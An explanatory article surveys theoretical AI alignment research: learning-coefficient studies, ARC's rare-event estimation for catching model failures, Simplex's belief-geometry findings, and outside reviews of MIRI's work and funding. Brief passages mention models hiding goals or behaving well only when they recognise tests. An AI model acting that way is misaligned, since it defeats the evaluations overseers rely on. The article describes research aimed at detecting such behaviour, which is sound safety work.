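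Researchers later used a refined version of λ to track how attention heads, the components that move information between words, specialise during training, according to *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026). *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) tested Pythia, a family of open language models, and found that models with lower estimates of λ were generally easier to compress without much loss of quality. This is expected from the theory, because a solution that tolerates imprecise parameters needs fewer digits to store.

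*Patterning* describes an attempt to control what a model learns. The experimenters changed how much weight a small language model's training gave to each kind of text, which sped up or delayed the development of the parts that continue earlier patterns. In a separate task, networks had to decide whether brackets were balanced, and at least two methods gave perfect answers on the training data. The experimenters could influence which method a network learned by choosing data that favoured a low λ for one of them.

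This is the result most relevant to alignment, because the two methods are indistinguishable in training but give different answers elsewhere. However, the experimenters knew both methods in advance, and a developer worried about a hidden goal in a large model would not have a list of candidate methods.

In 2023 Timaeus worked from the hypothesis that phase transitions, abrupt changes like the one from A to B, organise much of what networks learn. The strongest objection it knew of was that nobody knew how common such transitions are in real training, or whether they are a good target for alignment. Experiments since then have found stages in several small models, but have not shown that the dangerous abilities and values Timaeus hoped to detect would appear in the same way.

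### How much the learning coefficient explains

The estimates are hard to check. Mathematicians know the exact value of λ for some simple models, including networks of any depth whose layers only multiply and add. For other networks, researchers estimate it using the random wandering that Lau and colleagues introduced. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) warns that without known values it can be hard to tell whether the wandering has gone on long enough. The paper's algorithm always gives the exact value, but it works only for polynomials in two variables. An uncertain estimate may still be useful for comparing two moments in the same training run, since similar errors affect both.

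Joar Skalse, an AI safety researcher, made the more basic objection in 2023 that singular learning theory does not explain why neural networks do well on new data. He also doubted its significance for alignment. The theory shows that a learner prefers solutions with a low λ, but not that those solutions are the right ones. That depends on how the designer built the model.

For example, suppose a model fits curves of the form y = a³x + bx². The curve y = x² has λ = ⅔, because small changes to a near zero barely affect a³, while the straight line y = x has λ = 1. The learner therefore favours y = x², which has the lower λ. If the designer writes the same family of curves as y = ax + b³x², the two values swap and the learner favours straight lines. The theory is correct about both models, but it provides no way to determine which of them suits the world.

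Defenders reply that they take the network's design as given and use the theory to find out when a structure forms and which data produced it. The bracket experiment supports this reply. Resolution also concedes part of the objection, since it expects the theory to provide the "knobs" that control what a model learns, but not the right settings for them. Those would have to come from other research on how people can supervise AI systems. On this view, Skalse is right that singular learning theory cannot solve alignment alone, but the theory may still be useful.

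### ARC's search for reasons

ARC starts from the idea that striking regularities have reasons. Antena 3 gives the example of a coin that lands the same way up 1,000 times in a row, which would lead almost anyone to conclude that something is wrong with the coin. ARC likewise expects that if a neural network does something that would be an enormous coincidence for a random network, there is an explanation, and an algorithm should be able to use it.

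Eric Neyman of ARC stated a precise version in 2025. It concerns reversible circuits, which are programs that shuffle strings of 3n bits so that each input has its own output. 2^(2n) inputs end in n zeros, and in a random circuit each has about a 1 in 2^n chance of producing an output that also ends in n zeros. A random circuit should therefore have about 2^n such cases, and the chance of it having none is roughly e^(−2^n). For n = 10, this is about 1 in 10^445. Neyman conjectured that whenever a circuit has no such cases, there is a short explanation that a computer can check quickly, and that the same check would reject almost all random circuits, whatever explanation was offered. Extending the conjecture from circuits to trained networks would require further work.

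ARC calls the explanations heuristic arguments. They are less certain than proofs, because they treat quantities as unrelated until someone points out a connection. They also differ from ordinary testing. Suppose someone runs a program on 100 of its 2^n possible inputs and gets 1 every time. A statistician would estimate that its average output is about 1. If a simple argument about the program's structure leads to an estimate of 0, ARC's estimate would rise only to 100/2^n, because the 100 results give no reason to expect the same from the remaining inputs. It would rise to 1 if someone explained why the program always outputs 1.

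Treating evidence this way guards against models that behave well only because they recognise tests. ARC wants an estimate that is based on how the model works and does not assume that the model behaves the same outside tests as it does in them.

The practical aim is to estimate the chance of rare disasters. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives the example of a second AI system that labels each of a model's outputs as catastrophic or safe. Suppose it labels an output catastrophic only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. It would take about 10^18 random inputs to see one, but someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each separately, with about three million tests in total. Developers could then train the model to reduce the estimated probability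 of a catastrophe, even if nobody had ever seen one.

### The experiments of 2024

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton (2024) tried this on three small but real language models. The models were transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots, with one, two and four layers. Wu and Hilton fed each model eight kinds of random text, such as English words, Spanish words and fragments of computer code. For each pairing of model and text type, they picked 256 tokens (words or parts of words) that the model would output next with a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

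To find the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion random inputs. They allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. In 65,536 random inputs, a one-in-100,000 output would appear 0.66 times on average and a one-in-a-billion output 0.00007 times, so ordinary sampling would usually give an estimate of zero.

The paper compared two approaches to estimating the probability of a rare output. Importance sampling searches for inputs that make the output more likely, then corrects for having favoured them. If it makes an input 1,000 times more common than it should be, it counts each appearance as one thousandth. Activation extrapolation, which was closer to ARC's theory, uses the numbers inside the model just before the model chooses an output. The main version splits the numbers for each input into two uncorrelated parts and combines each first part with every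 second part, so 65,536 inputs could in principle produce 4.3 billion artificial cases.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better. Wu and Hilton developed the methods on four kinds of text, then tested them on the other four, and the results were similar on both sets. They remained interested in activation extrapolation because importance sampling has to find an input that causes the failure. It will probably miss a disaster whose trigger nobody can find.

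In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026), researchers outside ARC, identified two weaknesses. First, activation extrapolation treats the two parts as independent, although they are only uncorrelated. If extreme values in one part tend to accompany extreme values in the other, the method misjudges how often they occur together. In practice it tended to overestimate rare events. Second, Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know when checking a real model for an unseen failure.

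Parulekar and Liu proposed estimating the probability of a rare event in steps. A probability of one in a billion, for instance, is the product of nine 10% chances, and each step is common enough to sample. Their method was less biased than ARC's in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equally biased in the two-layer model. ARC's method could still score better when underestimates were penalised much more heavily than overestimates, because it usually overestimated. Their work is a good example of outsiders using and improving on alignment theory, though it used the same small models.

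### Competing with sampling

In 2025 ARC set itself a clearer standard, the matching sampling principle. It states that for any type of network, some algorithm can use the network's structure to estimate its average output at least as accurately as random sampling, in about the same time. The algorithm may also use a short explanation of the network. ARC requires good estimates across many randomly chosen questions about the same network, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

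The Alignment Research Center (ARC) began with simpler problems. One was to estimate the chance that a random point lies on the correct side of every plane in a random set. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes methods for this and other problems, including random logic puzzles. These problems contain no learned structure to explain.

Random neural networks came next. A single artificial neuron shows why calculation can beat sampling. Many neurons pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. If the input follows a standard bell curve, the neuron's average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Sampling takes about 3,400 inputs to estimate this average with a typical error of 0.01.

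Deeper networks have no such simple formula. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wilson Wu (also of ARC), Lecomte and colleagues (2026) instead followed a summary of all possible inputs through the network. The summary consists of cumulants, which are averages, covariances and higher-order measures of how far the numbers depart from a bell curve. At each layer the algorithm calculates a new summary from the old one. Tracking cumulants up to a higher order K usually makes the result more accurate but takes longer.

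For networks of fixed depth, Wu and colleagues proved that their best algorithm can reach a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor that grows in proportion to the network's width, provided that the required accuracy is high enough. The proof covers neurons whose response is a polynomial. The experiments used the more common neurons described above, in networks 256 neurons wide:

- With two hidden layers, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling.
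- With four hidden layers, they were about 10 to 100 times as efficient.
- With eight hidden layers, they became worse than sampling when K reached 4.

They also confirmed two predictions about the algorithm's errors. The theory implied that the average squared error should fall in proportion to 1/n^K as the width n grows, so with K = 2, doubling the width would cut the error to a quarter. The error did fall at this rate in wide networks. The theory also implied that the error would stop falling if they removed two specific corrections from the algorithm, and it did.

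The researchers also tested the algorithm on rare events, by changing the network so that its output counted how often a certain value exceeded 3. With about as much computing as sampling needs for 5,695 inputs, the algorithm had a relative error below 30% for events 100 times rarer than one in 5,695. Sampling does worse than guessing zero for events that rare. The algorithm could also train a small network to imitate another, though slightly less efficiently than the usual method. All these comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. Other parts of the program took up most of the running time, which the researchers expect to reduce with better programming.

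Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the basic method dates from 2022, and says that the goal of beating sampling led to the details that made it work. To improve the algorithms further, the organisation launched a public contest with the competition website AIcrowd. The contest lets outsiders check the claims by comparing an estimate with the true average of a random network.

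### From random networks to trained ones

The guarantees that Wu and colleagues proved apply to networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing and so have no goals to worry about. They do not extend to trained networks, where gradient descent has arranged the parameters in ways that would almost never occur at random. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the result to the first case in a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder.

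ARC plans to watch a network during training and record each new structure as it forms, because examining only the finished network could in theory miss a hidden danger. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn anything from its code beyond what it outputs. If a finished network were scrambled in this way, no analysis of its parameters alone would reveal the danger. By 2025 ARC had made partial progress on networks with two layers of parameters, of which only the second had been trained.

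In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview, a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) says he knows of no non-trivial problem of finding and using structure that ARC fully understands, and that continued failure on simple examples would be "a huge red flag". He also says ARC has spent little time on real data or on deciding what behaviour to train for. ARC once hoped to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but it has still not made that idea into a precise mathematical claim.

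David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a little over a year, reached a more negative conclusion, which he explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*. One of his objections concerns how to divide limited effort among all the things a network does. A complete explanation of a large model would be impossibly long, so an algorithm must decide which behaviours to explain. He says that solving this problem is crucial to explaining anything interesting, and extremely hard. An algorithm that explains only what improves the average loss may ignore a rare disaster, which hardly affects the average.

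Matolcsi recalls in *David Matolcsi's Shortform* that, within minutes, outsiders usually reached questions he could not answer. They asked what kind of mathematical object a heuristic argument is, and what it means for one to explain a behaviour. The matching sampling principle partly answers these questions, because an explanation now counts as good if it leads to accurate estimates. ARC still has no formal definition of "mechanistic", its word for an algorithm that reasons from structure, but says its researchers' shared judgement is enough to guide the work for now.

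ARC predicted that calculation could match sampling in random networks, then demonstrated it with proofs, measurements and public code. The principle remains a conjecture for trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety.

### Simplex and the geometry of belief

Simplex's predictions concern an observer who sees a machine's output but not its internal state. Suppose the machine is in state A or B. It has an 80% chance of printing a 1 in state A and a 20% chance in state B, and after each symbol it has a 90% chance of staying in the same state. An observer who initially considers both states equally likely and sees a 1 should give A a probability of 80%. Because the machine may then change state, the probability of A at the next step is 74%, and the chance of another 1 is about 64%. If a second 1 appears, the probability of A for the step after that rises to about 84%.

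With two states, the observer's belief is a point on a line. With three, it is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. Each new symbol moves the point, and for some machines the points an observer can reach form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

Adam Shai, Paul Riechers and colleagues predicted in 2024 that a transformer trained only to predict the next symbol would contain this pattern. They trained a small transformer on the output of a three-state machine and calculated the correct belief for each sequence. They then fitted a linear map from the numbers inside the network to the points in the triangle, and it reproduced the fractal. The pattern was absent before training and became clearer during it, so the method alone did not produce it.

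The researchers also tested whether the network stored more than its prediction of the next bit. One process generates two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. Whatever the first bit is, the second has a 50% chance of being 1, but an observer must remember the first bit to predict the third. When the researchers looked at all the network's layers together, they found that it did distinguish between histories that lead to the same next prediction. The last layer alone did not preserve these distinctions clearly.

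This is an unusually direct confirmation, because the theory specified a complicated shape before anyone looked for it. The presence of the information is less surprising, since any good predictor needs it, and finding it with a linear map does not prove that the network uses it. In 2025 Mateusz Piotrowski, Riechers, Shai and another colleague addressed part of this concern by working out how attention heads could update beliefs. Transformers process many positions in parallel and cannot simply revise a belief one symbol at a time, so the theory predicted particular distortions in the geometry, which the researchers found in trained networks.

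Riechers, Shai and a colleague also extended this work to more complicated sources of data. They studied processes that an ordinary hidden machine could reproduce only with infinitely many states, but that the mathematics of quantum theory can describe compactly. Networks trained on these processes represented the compact version, even though they ran on ordinary computers.

In 2026 Simplex turned to data from several independent sources. If the sources are five three-state machines, a full description of an observer's beliefs about them needs 242 numbers, because the machines have 243 possible combinations of states. Describing each machine separately needs only ten in total. Small transformers tended to learn the separate descriptions, and early in training they did so even when the sources were not quite independent.

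This result offers some hope for large language models, since separate descriptions would be much easier to find than one enormous geometry. But Simplex could check its predictions because it had built the machines that produced the data. Nobody knows the hidden process behind ordinary text, so nobody can calculate the correct beliefs and compare them with what a chatbot represents.

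## What did outside reviewers find when they checked the work?

### Karnofsky's criticism of 2012

Donors often asked the charity evaluator GiveWell about the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called. GiveWell (2010) took the dangers of AI seriously but did not consider the institute a strong opportunity for donors. Two years later GiveWell's co-executive director, Holden Karnofsky, published a long explanation of why he would not recommend the institute.

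The institute hoped to prove that a superhuman AI's goals were safe before anyone switched it on. Karnofsky (2012) put the chance of disaster above 90% even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked such a proof and found nothing wrong. He argued that the definition of safety might be mistaken or the machine might misunderstand the world, and that nobody would have run an experiment that could reveal the error. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers still find mistakes in security proofs after decades of practice.

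Karnofsky also thought the institute had overlooked a safer design, which he called a tool. A tool works out the best action and displays it, as Google Maps does with a route, and the user decides whether to follow it. An agent, by contrast, carries out the action it has calculated. He expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, and thought such a tool could help people solve the remaining problems, which would make earlier theories unnecessary.

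A system administrator who commented on Karnofsky's essay, *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, doubted that people would stop at tools that only give answers. Whenever one of the administrator's own programs gave reliable answers, the next step was to let it act on them with as little human input as possible. AI companies have since done much the same with language models, which weakens this part of Karnofsky's criticism.

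His doubt about the work's relevance has held up better. He thought there was a more than 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "friendly" and "unfriendly" goals would turn out to be meaningless, irrelevant or unimportant for the AI that people actually built. He compared some of the work to trying to design Facebook before the internet was in use.

Karnofsky had just as many doubts about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements, published little for its size and had no clear targets that would show whether it was failing. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements that would justify this. In 2009 someone stole $118,803 from the institute, 22% of that year's budget. He considered this a major failure of hiring or financial controls.

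Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, because so much was at stake. Karnofsky (2016) recalls that for some time he thought this was his main disagreement with them. He rejected the argument and advised donors who cared about such risks to set money aside until better organisations appeared.

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's new executive director, said that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct, especially about past management, or ones the institute had never answered clearly. He added that three or four people now checked the bank accounts regularly, and that he had solved most management problems by reading what experts recommended and asking people who had dealt with the same problem. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most told him nobody there had ever asked for their advice before.

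### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy, and MIRI had become a full-time research group. Open Philanthropy was considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers. Open Philanthropy's staff found MIRI's work hard to judge, so they organised a review of five results that MIRI considered particularly noteworthy.

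They asked MIRI to favour papers by newer staff, which would show what additional employees might contribute. This also avoided older work that Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, might have helped to write.

Seven computer science professors and a graduate student served as outside reviewers. Christiano and three other advisers, Dario Amodei, Christopher Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, divided up the four papers so that two advisers examined each paper in detail. Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. The advisers and the staff responsible for the grant then met for a full day to compare impressions.

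Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes the questions for the outside reviewers and the advisers. The outside reviewers assessed whether a paper's argument held up, what the paper added to existing knowledge, how long a graduate student or an expert would need to produce something similar, and whether the paper improved understanding of how to reason well with limited time to calculate. The advisers answered questions about AI safety, such as whether the obstacle MIRI had in mind was real, how much the paper did to overcome it, and whether another approach would work better.

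Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, made forecasts before the reviews began. He published them in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

| Result | Subject | Soares's forecast of a good outside review | What reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | Software for reasoning about a proof system within the same system | 10% | Technically impressive |
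| *Optimal Predictors* (unfinished draft) | Good estimates for calculations that are too hard to complete | 25% | Very mixed opinions |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Probabilities that respect logical links between statements | 20% | Sound, but of doubtful importance |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | Predictions when results arrive very late | 8% | Gaps in the proof and little that was new |
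| Logical induction (not yet written up) | A method with the strengths of the previous two | None | No outside review |

The first paper was a clear exception to the generally lukewarm response. Its outside reviewer estimated that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. But the reviewer noted that the software had not yet been used on any realistic example, such as a program that checks its own updates. One adviser considered the work about as promising as other AI safety research. Another thought it less promising, because future AI would probably rely on rules of thumb and seldom need to prove theorems about itself.

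The reviewers disagreed about how hard the paper on delayed results was to produce. One thought an expert could reproduce the main ideas in a couple of weeks, though a correct proof might take a month or two. The other thought any competent graduate student with enough mathematics could do it in a day or two.

An adviser who read *Inductive Coherence* questioned whether its guarantee had much to do with safety, because the guarantee describes what a system will do given unlimited time. A system that misses some patterns can be safe if it estimates its own uncertainty accurately, and one that meets the guarantee could still treat something it had not proved as certain when it had to act. The adviser preferred research on faults in existing methods, and gave the example of a learning algorithm that systematically overestimated how well things would go until researchers corrected it.

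Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made limited progress. It compared the reviewed work to what an intelligent, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years, and its advisers thought a supervised student would have done substantially more. This was poor for an organisation that spent $1.65 million in 2015, although the comparison does not measure what the whole budget bought, because it covered only selected results and MIRI had published other papers in the same period.

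The advisers were even more doubtful about the usefulness of the research. Most did not think solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to making AI safe. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced AI powerful enough to transform society within 20 years. Ten years later, nearly all advanced AI is built with deep learning.

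### Why MIRI still received $500,000

Open Philanthropy thought it could defend giving MIRI any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year. It chose $500,000, about what it expected to give some of the better academic groups in the field, although it did not think MIRI's research alone was worth as much as theirs.

Part of the reason was that the funder doubted its own judgement. Few people were clearly qualified to assess MIRI, and Christiano, who had thought about these questions longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good because MIRI had few other sources of funding.

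Other reasons for the funding had little to do with the five results. MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail, as early as 2001, and had encouraged other people who went on to do useful work. It had also just started a second research programme, closer to ordinary machine learning. Part of the money compensated MIRI for the many hours its senior staff had spent on the review.

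Open Philanthropy also warned that MIRI's undiplomatic manner had made some mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the subject. It expected to renew the grant after one year, but was unlikely to keep funding MIRI beyond two or three years unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable.

### MIRI's reply

Soares agreed with many of the individual criticisms, and he did not find *Inductive Coherence* or the paper on delayed results particularly compelling by itself. He was interested in them because one method respected logical connections between statements, the other learned from patterns, and the obvious ways of doing each were incompatible. MIRI's attempts to combine the two methods led to logical induction. The reviewers therefore judged two preliminary steps separately, without the result that made them worthwhile.

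They could not have reviewed that result in the normal way because MIRI had not finished writing it up and had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Instead, only Dewey and Christiano heard a presentation and wrote reviews. MIRI released the paper in September 2016, after Open Philanthropy had made its decision.

MIRI and Open Philanthropy also disagreed about which papers to review. Soares had counted the two preliminary papers as one result. His fifth result was a paper on how agents can learn to predict one another, which the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, a respected academic meeting, had accepted. He gave it a better than 40% chance of a good outside review, higher than for any of the papers Open Philanthropy chose. According to MIRI, Open Philanthropy left it out because it did not meet other criteria. The review may therefore have underestimated the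 best work MIRI could do.

Soares thought most of the remaining disagreement came from two assumptions. He was more pessimistic than the advisers about making very capable AI safe without a thorough understanding of how it reasons. He also thought basic research could more easily influence what kind of transformative AI people built first. Anyone who rejects either assumption will see much less value in MIRI's work, even if its theorems are correct.

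He accepted that practical systems would use rules of thumb, but argued that if those rules approximate an ideal method that does not work, they probably won't work well either. When reviewers complained that an algorithm was far too slow, he answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that even a hopelessly slow method was progress because the standard theories of ideal learning cannot be computed at all.

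Before the review, Yudkowsky had warned against looking for difficult mathematics. He expected the useful ideas in AI safety to have very simple cores, which a reviewer might read in three paragraphs and think anyone could have come up with. He thought a complicated proof often meant that MIRI was still confused. This is plausible, since a good definition can look obvious afterwards. But it also makes an unimpressed review almost useless to a donor, because MIRI expected that response whether or not it was making progress. Open Philanthropy recognised the difficulty but could not think of a convincing alternative test.

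### Readers who were not persuaded

In the autumn of 2016 MIRI discussed the review publicly with its supporters. One critic could not understand why MIRI had submitted papers that it did not consider technically impressive, when doubts about technical quality were the obvious reason for a review. He also thought it unlikely that the reviewers had misunderstood, because Christiano and Dewey had both worked with MIRI before and Dewey had spent 100 hours on the question. He wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". If MIRI could not convince someone like Dewey, he thought it had little chance of working with the wider AI community.

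Soares blamed himself for much of the confusion. Dewey had asked which specific failure an AI would suffer if its designers did not understand MIRI's problems, and Soares tried to answer. He later thought he should have explained at the start that MIRI did not choose its problems that way. When Dewey wrote down his understanding halfway through the review, Soares found many misunderstandings. This explains some of the disagreement, but a research programme will have trouble recruiting others if its director struggles to explain it to a well-informed colleague.

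Other readers were more favourable. One suspected that MIRI was building a useful theory but communicating it badly, and gave it the benefit of the doubt. An academic reported that MIRI was gaining respect among colleagues one might not expect to have heard of it.

The review may have reduced donations to MIRI. Its fundraiser that autumn brought in $589,248, against a target of $750,000. Soares wondered whether supporters were giving less because they expected Open Philanthropy to pay, or because they thought it wanted them to scale back their donations. The critic suspected that the mixed review had put them off. Later donations made up the shortfall.

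The critic bet $1,000 at even odds that Open Philanthropy's next assessment of the research would not be more favourable. He lost, and the money went to MIRI.

### What changed before the grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million a year later, mainly because one machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had since reviewed the work on logical induction very positively. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was similarly excited by MIRI's technical work. It had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

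Most of Open Philanthropy's advisers had not changed their minds. Open Philanthropy remained sceptical of MIRI's research, and Dewey published his own doubts in 2017. But there was now a stronger case that MIRI had a real chance of producing something extremely valuable, partly because its approach was so unusual.

One favourable opinion is weak evidence if a funder keeps looking until it finds one. If each of ten reviewers had a 10% chance of liking a worthless paper, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would like it. The evidence is stronger when the enthusiastic reviewer is one of the best qualified. The decision made sense as a bet on a small chance of a large success, but it does not show that the 2016 verdict was wrong.

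### Larks's comparisons and undisclosed research

Most donors couldn't afford to commission a dozen reviewers, but from 2016 to 2021 they could read an annual comparison by Larks, a pseudonymous writer who reviewed the year's research from a wide range of AI safety organisations. In *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, Larks compared this to GiveWell's role for global health charities.

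Larks compared each organisation's output for the year with its budget, and its savings with its planned spending to see how urgently it needed money. In 2016, for instance, MIRI had about $2.5 million in reserve and spent about $2 million a year, so it could have continued for 15 months without donations. Comparing output with budget can reveal an organisation that spends a lot and publishes little. But Larks was one person reading work from the entire field, so the review cannot replace a specialist's check of a proof.

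The method also depends on organisations publishing their results. In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep its research undisclosed by default, and release a result only if it decided there was a good reason to. It had begun new projects on how to build AI systems that people could understand, and feared that the same ideas might help others build dangerous AI sooner. It also wanted its researchers to be free to follow ideas without constantly worrying about whether they were safe to share.

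Larks had donated to MIRI for many years but declined in 2018 because of its lack of disclosure. Outsiders then had to rely on MIRI's reputation or on the judgement of the few people who had seen the work. Its agent foundations researchers still published some results, including finite factored sets, but donors could no longer compare the organisation's total output with its budget.

MIRI's reason for secrecy was coherent, but it depended on the research being powerful enough to be dangerous. The 2016 reviewers had doubted that MIRI's earlier work would have much practical effect. They had not seen the new projects, so their doubts did not settle whether those were powerful, and secrecy kept any similar group from judging them. In late 2020 MIRI acknowledged that this research had progressed more slowly than it had hoped and began to look for other approaches, but outsiders could not tell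 whether the ideas had been poor or just difficult to develop.

Confidential review would have been a reasonable compromise. A few specialists could have examined unpublished work and reported on its quality without revealing the content. MIRI had already accepted something like this in 2016, when Dewey and Christiano assessed logical induction before it was public.

Larks stopped the series after the 2021 comparison. It had become a huge and somewhat painful job, and Larks was never sure how many people it helped. Some donors said they had benefited, but few could say how much.

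### Can forum readers replace referees?

Critics object that forum votes do not replace peer review. A reader can vote for an essay because it is interesting or agrees with their views, and nobody has to check the difficult steps. A journal's referees are supposed to check those steps, and its editor can refuse to publish until the author corrects a mistake. Votes have sometimes mattered outside the forum. A commenter on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* who knew the institute's visiting fellows programme recalled that it scored participants largely on their LessWrong votes and conference papers.

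Defenders answer that ordinary referees lack the background to judge the work. Soares said MIRI chose questions that did not suit established methods because it hoped to find important problems that were easy but neglected. Its staff also worried that the pressure to publish would push researchers towards whatever journal editors already liked.

The 2016 review provides some evidence on both sides, because specialists and people familiar with MIRI read the same papers. Soares had said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result on delayed predictions incorrect. One outside reviewer then found several gaps in its main proof. In one step, MIRI's researchers had applied a bound to a number that depended on chance, although the bound holds only for a number fixed in advance. The other outside reviewer also doubted that the argument was rigorous. Open Philanthropy's adviser, who knew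 much more about MIRI's aims, found the proof needlessly complicated but did not identify these gaps. Jessica Taylor, a co-author, later published clarifications, and MIRI corrected the paper.

The same reviewer also asked why MIRI had not used a simple standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters that have done well so far. Soares answered that the paper contained an example designed to make that method fail. Suppose the results of 1,000 predictions all depend on a single coin toss and arrive together at the end. If the coin lands heads, a forecaster that always predicts heads appears to have been right 1,000 times, although it has been right only once. The standard method would give that forecaster far too much weight. If Soares is right, the reviewer, an expert in the subject, missed the main point of the example.

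Specialists are therefore needed to check the mathematics, even when they do not share the aims of the research. People familiar with alignment are better placed than these specialists to judge whether the problem matters for AI safety. Open Philanthropy divided the work in roughly this way, but it could find only one suitable outside reviewer for the paper on self-reference.

### Reviews since 2020

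It is unclear whether any funder has commissioned a comparable review of a theoretical group since 2020. The better-known assessments since then have had other purposes. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, an earlier edition of Arb Research's survey, included any research programme that its compilers had heard of and that at least one person had recently worked on, except secret work. It was not meant to judge whether the theorems were correct. The Alignment Project used expert reviewers, but they judged research proposals rather than completed research.

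The grants have grown much faster than the public evidence supporting them. In 2016 Open Philanthropy used twelve reviewers and about 100 hours of Dewey's time before giving MIRI $500,000, and it published most of what the reviewers wrote about the finished papers. Ten years later, under its new name, Coefficient Giving, it promised Resolution up to 320 times as much. It may have consulted experts privately, and it already knew some of the people involved, but other donors have no similar set of reviews to help them decide whether to give too.

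## Can the research matter for the AI systems now being built?

A theorem about agents can be correct without applying to the systems that AI companies build. Companies train those systems on data rather than writing them from a theory of goals and beliefs. Sceptics therefore doubt that much theoretical alignment research applies to present-day AI, and many of them expect superhuman AI to arrive before the theory is ready. Defenders answer that experiments on today's models cannot show how stronger ones will behave.

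### Ideal agents and trained networks

Daniel Dewey, who had studied MIRI's agenda for Open Philanthropy's review of 2016, explained his doubts about it the following year. He found MIRI's reasons hard to pin down, and settled on a simple version of its case:

1. Advanced AI will have a huge effect on the world, and at some point people may no longer be able to intervene.
2. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how an AI system should reason and decide will probably make many mistakes.
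3. Even minor mistakes are likely to be catastrophic.
4. Researchers should therefore work out such an account first.

Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying and that some mistakes could be catastrophic, but he doubted that MIRI's account would fit the AI that people actually built. MIRI wanted axioms that completely described good reasoning, and he had found no case where anyone had used such a description to predict, explain or fix a fault in a real AI system. An obvious candidate was AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learner that considers every computable explanation of what it observes. Two accomplished machine learning researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but MIRI claimed that its own approach would do much more than inspire researchers.

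He also thought that a practical system could only approximate an ideal reasoner, and that the approximation might lose the properties that made the ideal attractive. Even an accurate description might be useless, because someone could show that a neural network roughly approximates an ideal predictor and still learn nothing about how the network works or when it will fail.

Dewey gave the research about a 25% chance of applying to advanced AI. He thought a mature version had about a 20% chance of helping significantly if people did little other alignment research, and about a 10% chance if they did a reasonable amount. If the research had a 50% chance of maturing in time, the 10% would fall to 5%.

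Nate Soares of MIRI replied that he worried about small early choices that are hard to undo. For example, in the early 1970s the designers of the C programming language marked the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length at the start, and this still causes security holes. He did not expect most flawed AI designs to end in catastrophe. He thought a careful team would more often fail to build advanced AI, or see that its system was misaligned but not know how to correct it in a reasonable time.

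Soares also thought Dewey was looking for the wrong kind of application. Machine learning researchers use probability theory to justify their methods, although few programs follow it exactly. A theory of uncertainty about mathematics might help in the same way. It is more reasonable to expect this kind of help than a complete description of a working system. But logical induction, MIRI's best attempt at such a theory, has been public for ten years, and its best-known later use is in another theoretical paper.

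Soares has also predicted that the first powerful AI minds will be a "terrible spaghetti-code mess" with no clearly separate goal. The critic who replied at length to Altair's essay quotes this prediction against agent foundations, and doubts that the field's theories would describe such a mess. *Did the alignment community underestimate its power* makes the related complaint that theorists often allow their agents unlimited computing power and let them read one another's code, while a real agent has to calculate its next action in the time available. The essay describes its own view of the subject as uninformed.

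### Mathematics or science?

Altair expects agency to have a simple mathematical core, as computation did. His critic answers that computation may have been unusually easy to define. Other ideas that seem clear to most people, such as consciousness, have no agreed definition, and nobody knows whether agency is more like computation or consciousness.

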